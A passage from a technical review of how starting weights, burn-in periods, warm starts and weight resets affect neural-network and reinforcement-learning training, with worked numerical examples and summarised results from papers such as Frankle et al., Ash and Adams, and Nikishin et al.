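With copies made before any training, only a small network for handwritten digits passed the test. In the larger networks, the error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. So in those networks, the random starting weights did not determine which basin, in this sense, a run would reach.

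However, the barrier disappeared if the copies shared only the early part of their training. On CIFAR-10, this was the first 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 1.5% for VGG-16. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, it was 16% for Inception-v3 and 20% for ResNet-50. Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, so Frankle and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a full-length run for every copy after the split, and got the same results.

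A checkpoint from a few percent into training can therefore determine something that the random starting weights do not, but it does not determine everything about the finished network. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, networks that trained identically for the first 10% of training and then received different randomness varied almost as much in accuracy as networks that received different randomness from the start.

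### Valleys between control policies

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, applied the same method to policies that control simulated bodies. They measured return instead of loss, so a barrier here is a valley of low return. The policies came from million-step runs of TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

For each body, the paper compares 500 pairs of policies from the same run and 500 pairs from different runs. It tests 100 mixed policies along the line between each pair and counts how often the return falls below 10% of the lower of the pair's two returns. These drops were far more common between policies from different runs, while the return between policies from the same run barely dropped on average. In the plotted examples, even same-run policies at least 100,000 steps apart had no dip in return between them.

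Rahn and colleagues conjecture that each run specialises in one family of behaviours. But the runs differed in both starting weights and experience, so we cannot tell from the valleys which difference separated them. The same-run pairs also differ from those of Frankle and colleagues, because the later policy in each pair developed from the earlier one. The earliest checkpoint came after 50,000 steps, or 5% of the run, so the comparison does not show when a run became committed to one family. Researchers could test this by copying an agent at several points in training and letting each copy continue with different exploration.

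### What a valley can show

Two policies can behave identically even when there is a barrier between them. For example, a network that sums two hidden ReLU units with incoming weights of 1 and −1 computes the absolute value of its input. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between the two versions, however, both incoming weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input and can perform much worse than either version.

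*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) presents methods that reorder one network's units to match another's as closely as possible. This removed the barrier between some ResNets trained separately on CIFAR-10, but the result depends strongly on width. The ResNet-20 networks had to be 32 times as wide as usual, according to *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025). *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that large barriers remain between ResNet-20 networks of ordinary or double width even after reordering.

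Reordering a network's units can explain some barriers, but perhaps not all. A barrier that remains could reflect a real difference between the networks or a failure to find the best ordering. Either way, it would apply only to the straight line between their weights. Frankle and colleagues cite earlier studies that connected separately trained image classifiers by curved paths along which the error stayed nearly constant.

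Two networks may behave differently even if there is no barrier between them. Ito and colleagues averaged the weights of very wide networks without reordering their units, and accuracy fell by only 2.7 points for ResNet-20 and 1.3 points for VGG-11. They found that the averaged network behaves much like an ensemble of the two, which can work well even if the two make different errors. The barrier remained when they used weaker weight decay.

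Kiss and colleagues found a further sign that matched networks can still differ. In ResNet-20 networks 16 times the usual width, moving a network's weights 10% of the way towards those of a partner whose units had been reordered to match raised test accuracy by an average of 0.18 points, while moving them the same distance in a random direction gave no gain. If the networks had differed only in the order of their units, perfect matching would have made their weights identical, and mixing them would have changed nothing.

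Rahn and colleagues studied pairs of control policies from the same training run that had similar average returns but differed in how well they withstood a small change to their weights. Some walking policies kept their balance after almost any single training update, while others sometimes fell, even though no valley of low return lay between their weights. Comparing what two policies do in the same situations is therefore a better test of whether they behave alike than looking for a valley between their weights.

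## What burn-in periods do

Weight decay and noisy steps can erase traces of the starting weights as a by-product of training. Researchers also weaken the influence of starting conditions on purpose with a *burn-in*, an initial period whose results they don't use or during which they hold part of the system fixed. Some authors call this warm-up or pretraining. In agent training, a burn-in usually weakens the influence of a starting condition other than the policy's weights, and one common kind protects those weights.

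### Burn-in in Markov chain Monte Carlo

The term "burn-in" comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for estimating averages over a probability distribution that is hard to sample directly. A program moves at random between states, and each move depends only on the current state. The programmer chooses the move probabilities so that, over a long run, the program visits each state as often as the distribution requires. The first states depend on where the program started, so many users discard them as burn-in.

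Suppose a chain has two states, A and B. From A it moves to B with probability 0.1, and from B it moves to A with probability 0.2. In the long run it spends two thirds of its time in A. After n steps, the probability of being in A is

- 2/3 + (1/3) × 0.7ⁿ if the chain started in A
- 2/3 − (2/3) × 0.7ⁿ if it started in B

The gap between the two after n steps is 0.7ⁿ, which is about 0.03 after 10 steps and 0.0008 after 20. Discarding the first 20 states therefore removes almost all the influence of the start.

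Burn-in works here because the chain quickly approaches the same long-run probabilities, called its stationary distribution, from every start. If the switching probabilities were 0.00001 and 0.00002, the long-run shares would be the same, but the gap between the two starting states would still be 0.97 after 1,000 steps. If both switching probabilities were zero, the chain would never leave its starting state.

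A slow chain can appear to have settled when it has only explored the region where it started. Geyer, in *Introduction to MCMC*, calls this *pseudo-convergence* and warns that no check based only on the chain's output can rule it out. Finding a reliable burn-in length requires a detailed study of how fast that chain converges. Hobert and Jones write in *Honest Exploration of Intractable Probability Distributions via Markov Chain Monte Carlo* that most users don't attempt one.

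Geyer also argues that burn-in is unnecessary because it is only one way to find a good starting point. Any state acceptable as a sample is good enough, such as the last state of an earlier run. In his example, each value is 0.99 times the previous one plus random noise. A chain that starts ten standard deviations from the mean takes several hundred steps to reach its usual range, but a chain that starts at the mean needs no burn-in.

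In a long run, the start hardly matters because the bias it causes shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of samples, while the random error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. If the two-state chain starts in A and the user keeps all of the first 1,000 states, the estimated share of time in A is too high by about 0.001 on average, but its random error is about 0.035. In *Practical Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Geyer (1992) recommends basing all conclusions on one long run.

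### Whether network training meets the condition

Training a network is also a sequence of random moves between states, each consisting of the weights and any running averages the optimiser keeps. The finished policy comes from the last state rather than an average over all of them, so discarding the early checkpoints would not change it. The nearest equivalent of a longer burn-in is more training, which helps only if training erases the effect of the starting weights.

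In the two-weight model, training erases the influence of the starting weights only if it includes weight decay. With weight decay, that influence shrinks by a constant factor at each step, as in the two-state chain.

Larger networks have many equally good solutions, and ordinary training is probably too short to move between them. Frankle and colleagues observed that networks commit to a basin early in training, which resembles pseudo-convergence.

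The probabilities of the moves also change during training, but the standard Markov chain theory of burn-in assumes they stay the same. Learning rates usually fall, so later steps erase less of the starting weights' influence, and a reinforcement-learning agent's data changes with its policy. A longer burn-in period is therefore not guaranteed to make the starting weights irrelevant.

### Starting a recurrent network partway through an episode

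A recurrent network carries a memory state from one step to the next, so its action can depend on earlier observations. An agent with such a network often learns from short sequences drawn from the middle of old episodes, which are stored in a replay memory. The network needs a memory state for the first step of each sequence. If this state is all zeros, the network's first outputs can be badly wrong, and learning from them can damage the weights.

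Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an agent called R2D2 that addresses this problem. Liu, Gu and Liu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with World Model*, adopted its method and describe the choices:

- Start every sequence with a memory state of zero.
- Replay whole episodes, which gives a correct start but makes training slower and noisier.
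- Store the memory state along with the experience and reuse it later.
- Run the network over the first part of the sequence without learning from it, and use the memory state that results. This is the burn-in.

The network in Liu and colleagues' agent reads a 10-step prefix and then learns from 15-step sequences. Its weights stay fixed during the prefix, and the agent discards the outputs from those steps.

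How well burn-in works depends on how long the network retains information. Suppose its memory is a single number, and each step multiplies the old value by 0.5 before adding something new. After ten steps, an error in the starting value has shrunk to 0.1% of its original size. If the multiplier is 0.99, 90% of the error remains. A short burn-in is therefore least effective for the networks with the longest memories. This fits Liu and colleagues' account of the R2D2 experiments, in which burn-in noticeably improved performance but storing the memory state corrected the network's estimates more effectively. R2D2 uses both methods.

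Recurrent burn-in reduces dependence on the starting memory state. It does not directly reduce the influence of the policy's starting weights, because the current weights, including any traces they retain of the starting weights, compute every step of the burn-in prefix.

### Filling the replay memory before learning

Agents with a replay memory often collect some experience before their first update. Bjorck and colleagues' control agents, for example, began with a few thousand frames of random actions. Without this period, the first updates would all use a handful of nearly identical steps.

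If the actions during burn-in are uniformly random, the policy's starting weights do not affect the first data it learns from. But burn-in does not change those weights, and the policy soon supplies most of the data. If the agent samples its memory uniformly, 5,000 random steps make up, on average, half of each training batch when the memory holds 10,000 steps and 5% when it holds 100,000.

The benefit for the policy also depends on what chooses the actions. In *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks* (Han, Doya and Tani, 2019), the untrained policy collects the first data, so its starting weights still influence what goes into the memory. The burn-in is meant to prepare a different network, which summarises past observations for the policy. If both start learning together, the summaries keep changing while the policy learns to use them. If the network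 trains only at the beginning, it can fail later, when a better policy reaches situations missing from the early data.

Han and colleagues therefore use two such networks. One trains on the early data for 5,000 rounds and then stays fixed, and the other keeps learning alongside the policy. The pair performed better overall than one network alone. Here the initial period reduces the effect of an untrained environment model.

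No experiment described so far isolates how pre-filling affects the policy's dependence on its starting weights, because the paired runs by Bjorck and colleagues shared both starting weights and initial data.

### Training the critic while the policy waits

An untrained critic's estimates of future reward are close to meaningless, so it can quickly ruin a policy that starts out good. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, faced this problem with simulated robot arms that already had a usable controller. Their policy is

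action = controller's action + learned correction

The last layer of the correction network starts at zero, so the agent initially behaves exactly like the controller, whatever random values the other layers hold. The critic then trains, with the policy fixed, until its loss falls below 1.0. The correction network starts to learn only after this burn-in.

The burn-in period is meant to preserve the starting policy until the critic can evaluate changes to it, so it reduces dependence on the critic's starting weights. This is almost the reverse of burn-in in Markov chain Monte Carlo, which discards early samples to reduce the influence of the starting point.

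A language model that has already learned to reason step by step has even more skill that it could lose in training. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With ordinary PPO, its answers became much shorter soon after training began, and its scores fell.

Yuan and colleagues traced the shorter answers to the critic's starting weights, which, as is common practice, came from a reward model, a network trained to score complete answers. This model gives incomplete answers lower scores, so the critic's estimate tends to rise as an answer goes on, even if the answer isn't improving. PPO treats a rising estimate as a sign of good choices. Suppose the estimate rises by 0.01 with each token (a word or piece of a word), and PPO discounts later changes by a factor of 0.95 per token. A token far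 from the end then gets undeserved credit of 0.01/(1 − 0.95) = 0.2, while a token ten places from the end gets only 0.08. They conclude that this bias towards early tokens made the answers shorter.

Their remedy is to freeze the policy, generate answers with it, and train the critic to predict the rewards those answers receive. The table gives the share of problems solved in a single attempt. GRPO, which has no critic, scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem.

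| Training method | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and unbiased critic targets | 29.4 |
| The same, with discounting restored for the policy only | 41.9 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |

More burn-in was not always better. In a separate comparison, made after 100 steps of policy training, the score rose from 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining to 30.1% with 100, then fell to 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic overfitted, but they list only one score for each length, so the drop could be chance.

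*T1* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that work in a computer terminal, trains the critic and policy together during the burn-in, for one pass over a set of tasks. The main run then starts with the trained critic and the original policy. The paper measures the critic's accuracy by its explained variance, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than a constant. Without the burn-in, explained variance began at −33.6, which means that the variance of the errors was almost 35 times that of the rewards. It was negative for 30 of the 58 recorded steps. With the burn-in, it was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86. Outside language models, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a short period of critic pretraining improved the final performance of an image generator.

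A critic's initial training can affect the final policy even after the critic has largely caught up. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) started two runs from the same policy, a 35-billion-parameter language model, but with differently trained critics. One critic had trained only on answers from the starting policy. Only 5.0% of that policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, so the critic's training data contained few examples of successful long reasoning. The other critic had trained on answers from several policies of different strengths.

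The broadly trained critic was more accurate at first, though the gap narrowed as the other critic learned. The policy paired with the broadly trained critic still improved faster and reached a higher score within the same number of updates. This comparison is only suggestive, because the broader training set also differed in size and Shen and colleagues did not systematically measure variation between seeds.

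The scale of the critic's starting weights mattered mostly early in training. When Shen and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of the random weights in the critic's output layer from 0.01 to about 0.0005, the average loss over the first 20 updates fell from 0.72 to 0.45. Over the last 20 of 342 updates, the average loss was 0.24 with the larger starting weights and 0.21 with the smaller ones.

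Researchers disagree about whether the critic caused the earlier instability. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) attributes it to the way PPO updated the policy, because the instability recedes when each update is small and has low variance. The two explanations are compatible, since small policy updates also give a poor critic time to improve. The paper also notes that most reinforcement learning on language models now uses no critic, so critic burn-in does not apply there.

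### Learning-rate warm-up

Learning-rate warm-up raises the learning rate from near zero to its full value over an initial period. This keeps the first updates small without freezing any weights or discarding any data. Warm-up is useful with optimisers such as Adam, whose running averages contain only one gradient at the first step. Without warm-up, that step moves every weight by about the full learning rate, whether its gradient is large or tiny. The averages are more reliable after a few hundred steps.

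Warm-up therefore reduces dependence on the optimiser's initial state. It does little to erase the starting weights, and slightly delays their erasure as measured by the clocks of Das and colleagues. A linear warm-up over 1,000 steps adds as much to the weight-decay clock as 500 full-sized steps, and as much to the clock for random finite steps as about 333. Bjorck and colleagues tested warm-up on their control agents, but the combination of fixes that removed most of the failures did not rely on it.

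### Leaving early training out of the analysis

Researchers sometimes discard the early part of training only when they compare agents. In *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Borisyuk (2024) trained agents to find an invisible target in a maze within 200 steps. A new agent moves at random and learns almost nothing until it happens to reach the target, and the time this takes varies. Liu and Borisyuk therefore started each agent's learning curve when its average episode length first fell below 180 steps, and trained the agent for another 6 million steps.

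Discarding the burn-in period and shifting the learning curves accordingly makes it easier to compare how fast agents learn once they have started. The length of this period reportedly did not affect later learning. But the procedure changes only the analysis, so every agent keeps the weights it developed during the discarded period. If the starting weights affect how long an agent takes to find its first reward, the shifted curves hide that effect. An agent that never improves, like some of Bjorck and colleagues' walkers, would also have no point from which to start its curve, so researchers who use this procedure need to report such failures separately.

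### Burn-in cost in learning theory

The similar term *burn-in cost* has a different meaning. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the smallest amount of data at which an algorithm's guarantee on regret becomes as good as theoretically possible. Regret is the total reward an agent loses while learning, compared with the best policy.

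For a task with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, no algorithm can guarantee a regret much below √(SAH³K) after K episodes, once K is at least SAH. An earlier algorithm had a regret bound of √(SAH³K) + S²AH³, ignoring constants and logarithms. The extra term becomes negligible only when K exceeds about S³AH³, which is 10 billion episodes for a task with 100 states, 10 actions and 10 steps. The best earlier methods needed about 100 million episodes to reach the optimal rate, while the new algorithm achieves it from the first episode.

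Burn-in cost does not involve discarding data or freezing a network. These algorithms keep tables of estimates, so a lower burn-in cost does not show that a neural-network policy depends less on its starting weights.

### A common interval is not a common outcome

An initial period of exploration can largely erase the starting values of a Q-learning agent. Conjeaud (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, studies two such agents that repeatedly play a game, for example as firms setting prices. Each stores one Q-value per action. Conjeaud proves that if both keep trying every action with at least some fixed probability, then from any starting Q-values, all values eventually enter the interval from

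lowest payoff / (1 − γ) to highest payoff / (1 − γ)

and stay there. Here γ is the discount factor. A value above the interval falls whenever the agent updates it, and a value below it rises.

Suppose each firm earns 3 if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. With γ = 0, the interval runs from 0 to 5. If the learning rate is 0.1 and both firms choose prices at random, a value that starts at 1,000 typically enters the interval after 55 to 60 updates.

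But two agents can have all their Q-values in this interval and still behave differently. Suppose exploration stops, and from then on each firm charges the price with the higher Q-value:

| Q-value of high price (both firms) | Q-value of low price (both firms) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Both charge the high price and earn 3 forever |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | Both charge the low price and earn 1 forever |

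In each case, the chosen price earns more than its current Q-value, so that Q-value rises and the firms never try the other price. Conjeaud proves more generally that, when neither agent explores, some starting values within the interval lead to lasting cooperation, which raises the expected payoff above the competitive level.

If one firm keeps exploring, it eventually charges the low price many times in a row, and the other firm's Q-value for the high price drops below what the low price reliably earns. The other firm then switches to the low price for good, and the exploring firm learns to prefer it too. Conjeaud proves that this happens from every start in the interval, however small the exploration rate. If exploration stops, the long-run prices instead depend on the Q-values the firms hold at that moment.

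## Warm starts and weight resets

A *warm start* begins training from weights that earlier training produced. It makes use of the starting condition, whereas a burn-in usually makes some starting condition matter less. If ten agents start from the same checkpoint, none of the variation between them comes from random starting weights. But all ten start with what the checkpoint learned, including its mistakes, so the result depends on the data, objective and random seed used to train it.

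Suppose the two-weight model is first trained on input (1, 1) with target 1 and input (1, 0) with target 2. These examples fix the weights at (2, −1), whatever their initial random values. If later training uses only the first example, the model still outputs 2 on (1, 0) in every run, whereas random starts would give a different output each time. The warm start removes this variation, but a different target in the earlier training would have changed the output in every run.

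### Forms of warm start for agents

An agent can learn by imitation before it learns from rewards. *Pre-training Neural Networks with Human Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de la Cruz, Du and Taylor, 2017) tested this on three Atari games. A non-expert played each game for five rounds of at most five minutes, and a network learned to predict the player's action from the screen. The weights of its hidden layers then became the starting weights of a reinforcement-learning agent. This sped up learning in Pong and Beamrider but not in Freeway, where the agent trained from scratch also did poorly. In a separate test on Pong, pre-training on random play made learning worse than no pre-training, though the agent still seemed to approach a similar policy in the end.

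The researchers also measured how far the weights moved during reinforcement learning. In Pong, the mean squared difference between starting and final weights was 2.6 to 22 times smaller with pretraining than with a random start, depending on the layer. In Beamrider, it was 1.3 to 3.3 times smaller. The pretrained weights were therefore a better guide to the final weights than random ones. The original random weights did not necessarily survive, because pretraining had already changed them. These results also don't show how much the agents' behaviour depended on the particular demonstrations, which would require comparing several players.

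Another option is to copy weights from an earlier agent. *Distilling Motion Planner Augmented Policies into Visual Control Policies for Robot Manipulation* (2021) does this for a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube, lifts a can or fits a leg to a table. The earlier agent received the exact positions of all objects and could use a path-planning program, while the new one received only small images. The new agent's policy started from a network trained to imitate the earlier agent, and its critic started from the earlier agent's critic. The new agent succeeded in nearly every attempt on all three tasks well before a million steps. With random starting weights, the same method had little or no success after 1.2 million steps.

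The new agent's final skill depended little on how good the earlier agent was. On the lifting task, one version of the earlier agent succeeded in 41.4% of attempts and a longer-trained version in 95.0%, but the new agent reached 99.0% with either. The new agent also kept learning from recorded attempts by the imitating network, so it inherited data as well as starting weights.

*Jump-start* methods use an old policy as a guide without copying its weights. The old policy controls the first part of each episode, and a new policy that starts with random weights controls the rest. As the new policy improves, it takes over earlier, until it controls whole episodes. The guide influences the new policy only through the situations it leads to, so two new policies with the same guide can still differ because of their random starting weights.

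A warm start can also apply to only part of an agent, as with the pretrained critics described earlier. A partial warm start may not make results more consistent. When Bjorck and colleagues gave their control agents pretrained image-processing layers, the spread in scores hardly changed.

### Why a warm start can end up worse

A company that adds new images to its training data every day could save computation by continuing from its classifier's current weights instead of retraining from random ones. Ash and Adams (2019) tested this approach in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained networks on half of the CIFAR-10 training images and then on all of them, and compared these with networks trained on all the images from random weights. The table gives accuracy on images not used in training.

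| Network and optimiser | Fresh start (%) | Warm start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Linear classifier, Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The warm-started ResNets fitted their training images as well as the freshly initialized ones did, but they did worse on new images. A few epochs of initial training on half of the data were enough to cause this gap. Warm starting hurt the linear classifier very little, which makes sense because its training leads to the same lowest loss from any starting weights.

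Ash and Adams then tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started ResNets matched the fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, so warm starting saved little time. Their final weights also had little correlation with their starting weights, which suggests that they caught up by forgetting what they had learned in the first stage.

Ash and Adams trained a ResNet on one set of images, then used its weights as a warm start for training on part of another. The warm start often did better than a fresh start when there was little new data, but the fresh start frequently did better when there was more. When the two datasets were dissimilar, the fresh start was sometimes better regardless of the amount of new data.

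*Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. Some researchers use the term for networks that can no longer fit new data well, and others for networks that fit it but generalise poorly. According to *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), modern networks with a warm start generally have only the generalisation problem. Poor fitting appears mostly in small networks after prolonged training.

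### Shrink and perturb

Ash and Adams propose a simple change to the inherited weights before each new round of training:

new starting weight = λ × inherited weight + noise

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. For example, an inherited weight of 0.5 with λ = 0.6 and noise of 0.004 gives a new starting weight of 0.304. Setting λ = 1 with no noise gives an ordinary warm start, and setting λ = 0 gives a fresh start.

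Shrinking the weights makes a network less confident without changing its predictions much. In a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the outputs by 0.6³ = 0.216. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's output is 4 higher, which gives it a probability of 98.2%. Shrinking reduces the difference to 0.864 and the probability to 70.3%. The network still predicts the correct class, but its loss on this example rises from 0.018 to 0.352.

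Ash and Adams think the method works because shrinking the weights brings the gradients from old and new examples closer in size. In an ordinary warm start, the old examples have almost no loss left, so the new ones produce much larger gradients and dominate the updates.

In their main test, a ResNet received CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and trained to convergence each time. With λ = 0.6 and a noise scale of 0.01, it matched the accuracy of a network that restarted from random weights every time and trained much faster. *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* also reports better generalisation with shrink and perturb on every dataset tested. Adding weight decay and randomly altering the images brought the warm-started networks even closer to fresh ones.

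The method also weakens traces of the original random weights. In the two-weight model, training on (1, 1) never changes w₁ − w₂, but each round of shrinking multiplies it by λ = 0.6. A starting difference of 2 falls to 1.2 after one round and 0.012 after ten. Over those ten rounds, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight adds a new random difference of about 0.018. The model's output on (1, 0) then depends more on the recent noise than on the original weights.

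### Restoring the learning rate and the size of the weights

Weights tend to grow during training, which can make a network harder to change. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) describes this with an *effective learning rate*, the size of the updates relative to the size of the weights. In batch-normalised networks like the ResNets of Das and colleagues, doubling the size of a normalised layer's weights cuts this rate to a quarter with plain gradient descent and to half with Adam. Learning-rate schedules usually lower it further.

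Their remedy is to keep the size of the weights fixed and raise the learning rate again when new data arrives, which they call re-warming. They trained image classifiers for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or all of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 epochs on all of it. With re-warming and fixed weight size, all three groups reached the same final accuracy, so the warm start no longer reduced accuracy. Re-warming worked less well when the weights were free to grow.

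In Atari games, agents trained with few updates per step recovered faster from re-warming the learning rate than from having their weights reset. With many updates per step, repeated re-warming often improved scores but made learning unstable in some games. The best approach was to re-warm several times early on and then keep the learning rate low.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, shrink the weights throughout training instead. After each update, they multiply every layer's weights by

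(λ × starting size + (1 − λ) × current size) / current size

If a layer has grown from size 10 to size 20 and λ is 0.01, the method multiplies its weights by 0.995, which shrinks the layer to 19.9. The method also adjusts the bias terms to match, so a ReLU network's outputs all change by the same factor and its classifications stay the same.

They tested this on networks that trained first on half of a dataset and then on all of it. In a large network, VGG-16, rescaling gave higher accuracy than shrink and perturb, while ordinary weight decay did not help. In smaller networks, weight decay was often enough to match or beat a fresh start. Rescaling makes later updates larger relative to the weights, so they can overwrite more of what the network has learned. A single rescaling does not remove that learning by itself, because it preserves the ratios between the weights in a layer.

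### Critical learning periods

Young animals need certain kinds of visual experience for their sight to develop normally, and some researchers have found a similar effect in neural networks. Networks that first trained on blurred images for long enough did not reach the accuracy of networks trained only on sharp images, even after later training on sharp ones. The researchers called the early phase a *critical learning period*.

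Pawlak (2025) reproduced the effect in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* and found that it depends heavily on the learning rate. A ResNet-18 was trained first on heavily pixelated images and then on clean ones for 160 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, so after 140 epochs of pixelated images it was only 0.0014, and the network's updates were very small when training on clean images began. Returning the learning rate to 0.1 at that point almost closed the gap, and closed it completely for networks that had begun with 1,000 clean images, the equivalent of a warm start.

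Weight decay may explain part of this recovery. Pawlak used a weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128, which gives about 390 steps per epoch. In the two-weight model, 160 epochs with these settings would remove about 48% of an old difference between the weights if the learning rate restarted at 0.1, but less than 1% if it continued from 0.0014. Removing half of the difference would not be enough for a full recovery, so the larger steps probably also helped in other ways.

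High average accuracy can hide lasting effects of early training. In another experiment, Pawlak degraded the images of only some classes early in training. The trained networks later misclassified many images from the other classes as belonging to the degraded classes, and restoring the learning rate helped less with these errors.

### Agents that overfit their early experience

Agents can have a similar problem, and it can be worse because an agent that acts poorly also collects poor data. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines *primacy bias* as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning.

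They demonstrated this with SAC agents that control a simulated four-legged body. In an extreme test, the agents collected 100 steps of experience and made 100,000 updates on them before normal training began. The agents had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

In a second experiment, agents that made nine updates per step learned badly. The researchers gave all the experience those agents had collected to new agents with random weights and the same settings, and the new agents quickly approached the best possible performance. The experience had been good enough to learn from, but the failing agents' weights had prevented them from using it. This is strong evidence that inherited weights can affect an agent's performance for a long time, although the harmful weights here came from early learning and not directly from the random draw.

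As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues *reset* some or all of the network to random values at regular intervals while keeping the replay memory. The table gives average scores, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. SPR and DrQ are agents that learn from images.

| Agent and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated bodies | 501 | 656 |
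| DrQ, simulated bodies | 569 | 762 |

How much to reset depended on the task. Resetting the whole network worked for SAC, which receives measurements such as joint positions. For SPR, resetting only the last of five layers worked best, perhaps because the earlier layers had learned features of the images that were hard to relearn. Resets helped most when agents made many updates per step, and at 32 updates they more than doubled SAC's score. Emptying the replay memory as well made performance much worse.

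Resets also helped when they reused the original random seed and so returned the agent to its starting weights. They should not have helped if those weights had been the problem. Nikishin and colleagues conclude, as Bjorck and colleagues had, that a bad initial draw is not the main cause of such failures.

### Avoiding the drop in performance

After a full reset, an agent acts almost at random until it has relearned its task. With a full replay memory this may take only a few thousand steps, but a real robot could do damage in that time. *AltNet* (Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva, 2026) avoids this problem by training two networks. One acts while the other learns from the same experience. At regular intervals, the researchers reset the acting network and the other takes its place, so a reset network always trains before it acts again.

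The AltNet experiments used four simulated bodies, with either one or four updates per step. The average return over all of training was 580 with AltNet, 516 with ordinary resets and 419 for SAC without resets. An earlier method, which resets one member of a group of networks at a time, averaged 547. AltNet's gain over this method was statistically clear in only two of the eight conditions. On a running task with one update per step, ordinary resets lowered the average return from 616 to 530, while AltNet raised it to 658.

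AltNet's performance did not depend on having more weights, since two smaller networks with the same total number did about as well. But performance got worse when the researchers stopped the resets after 400,000 steps, even though learning had almost levelled off. During training, SAC's weights grew and more of its units became inactive, and each reset reversed both changes. Maheshwari and colleagues caution that nobody has yet found a single cause of plasticity loss, because every proposed sign has exceptions.

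Another approach is to reset individual units that contribute little. This is less drastic than resetting a whole network, but it still changes some weights abruptly. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, therefore move each unit only part of the way:

new incoming weights = (1 − r) × old weights + r × fresh random weights

Each partial reset also multiplies the unit's outgoing weights by 1 − r. The fraction r depends on the unit's utility, which is the average size of the gradient on its incoming weights compared with other units in the layer. With the standard settings, r is 0.015 for units with average or lower utility, and about 0.001 for a unit 20% above average. A unit that stays below average keeps half of each old incoming weight after 46 partial resets.

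In McCutcheon and colleagues' hardest test, a simulated ant-like robot ran for 400 million steps while the friction of the ground changed every 20 million. They counted a collapse whenever the return fell by at least 8,000 and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. None of the 15 runs with partial resets collapsed, while every other method had at least one collapse. When they lowered the threshold to 4,000, partial resets still had none, while standard training and each method that fully resets units collapsed in more than 40% of runs. In a sequence of simplified Atari games, the final score was 52.3 with partial resets, 15.0 with the next-best method and 1.9 with standard training. That comparison had only five runs per method, and scores varied widely between runs.

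### Pulling a network back towards its start

Most of these remedies reduce the influence of whatever the network held before, whether it came from the random draw or from early learning. *L2 Init* instead pulls the network back towards its original random weights. As Oh and colleagues describe it, the method adds a penalty to the loss:

(λ/2) × squared distance between the current weights and the original starting weights

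The two-weight model shows how this differs from the other remedies. Suppose the original random weights were (1, −1) and early training moved them to (2, −1), as in the example at the start of the section. Later training uses only the input (1, 1) with target 1, and any penalty is small but applied for a long time.

| Treatment | Final output on (1, 0) | What determines this output |
|---|---|---|
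| Ordinary warm start | 2.0 | Early learning |
| One shrink with λ = 0.6, noise ignored | 1.4 | Early learning, weakened |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | The current data and the pull towards zero |
| Reset to new random weights of (0.2, 0.6) | 0.3 | The new random draw |
| L2 Init | 1.5 | The original random draw |

In this example, early training had completely erased the influence of the original random weights, and L2 Init brings it back. L2 Init can therefore restore a network's ability to learn while making the result depend more on those weights. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, it usually helped small networks as much as weight decay did, but neither helped VGG-16.

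Versions of the same remedy can differ in which of these effects they have. Ash and Adams's version of shrink and perturb adds new random noise, which weakens traces of the network's original starting weights. Oh and colleagues used a simplified version for their comparison that mixes the original starting weights back into the inherited ones, partly restoring those traces.

Larger networks also allow remedies that act on only some of the weights. Resetting the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, including any traces of their random start. Partial resets gradually replace both the original weights and early learning, mainly in the less useful units. Re-warming the learning rate lets the current data overwrite both more quickly, without targeting either.

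Even a full reset does not remove all of the old policy's influence, because that policy chose the actions recorded in the replay memory. If its random starting weights led it to explore only one part of a maze, the new network would begin by learning about that part. Nikishin and colleagues also describe a method called ITER, which trains a fresh network to imitate the old one and uses no replay memory. The new network has different weights but is meant to behave the same way, so it could inherit a preference that came from the original weights.

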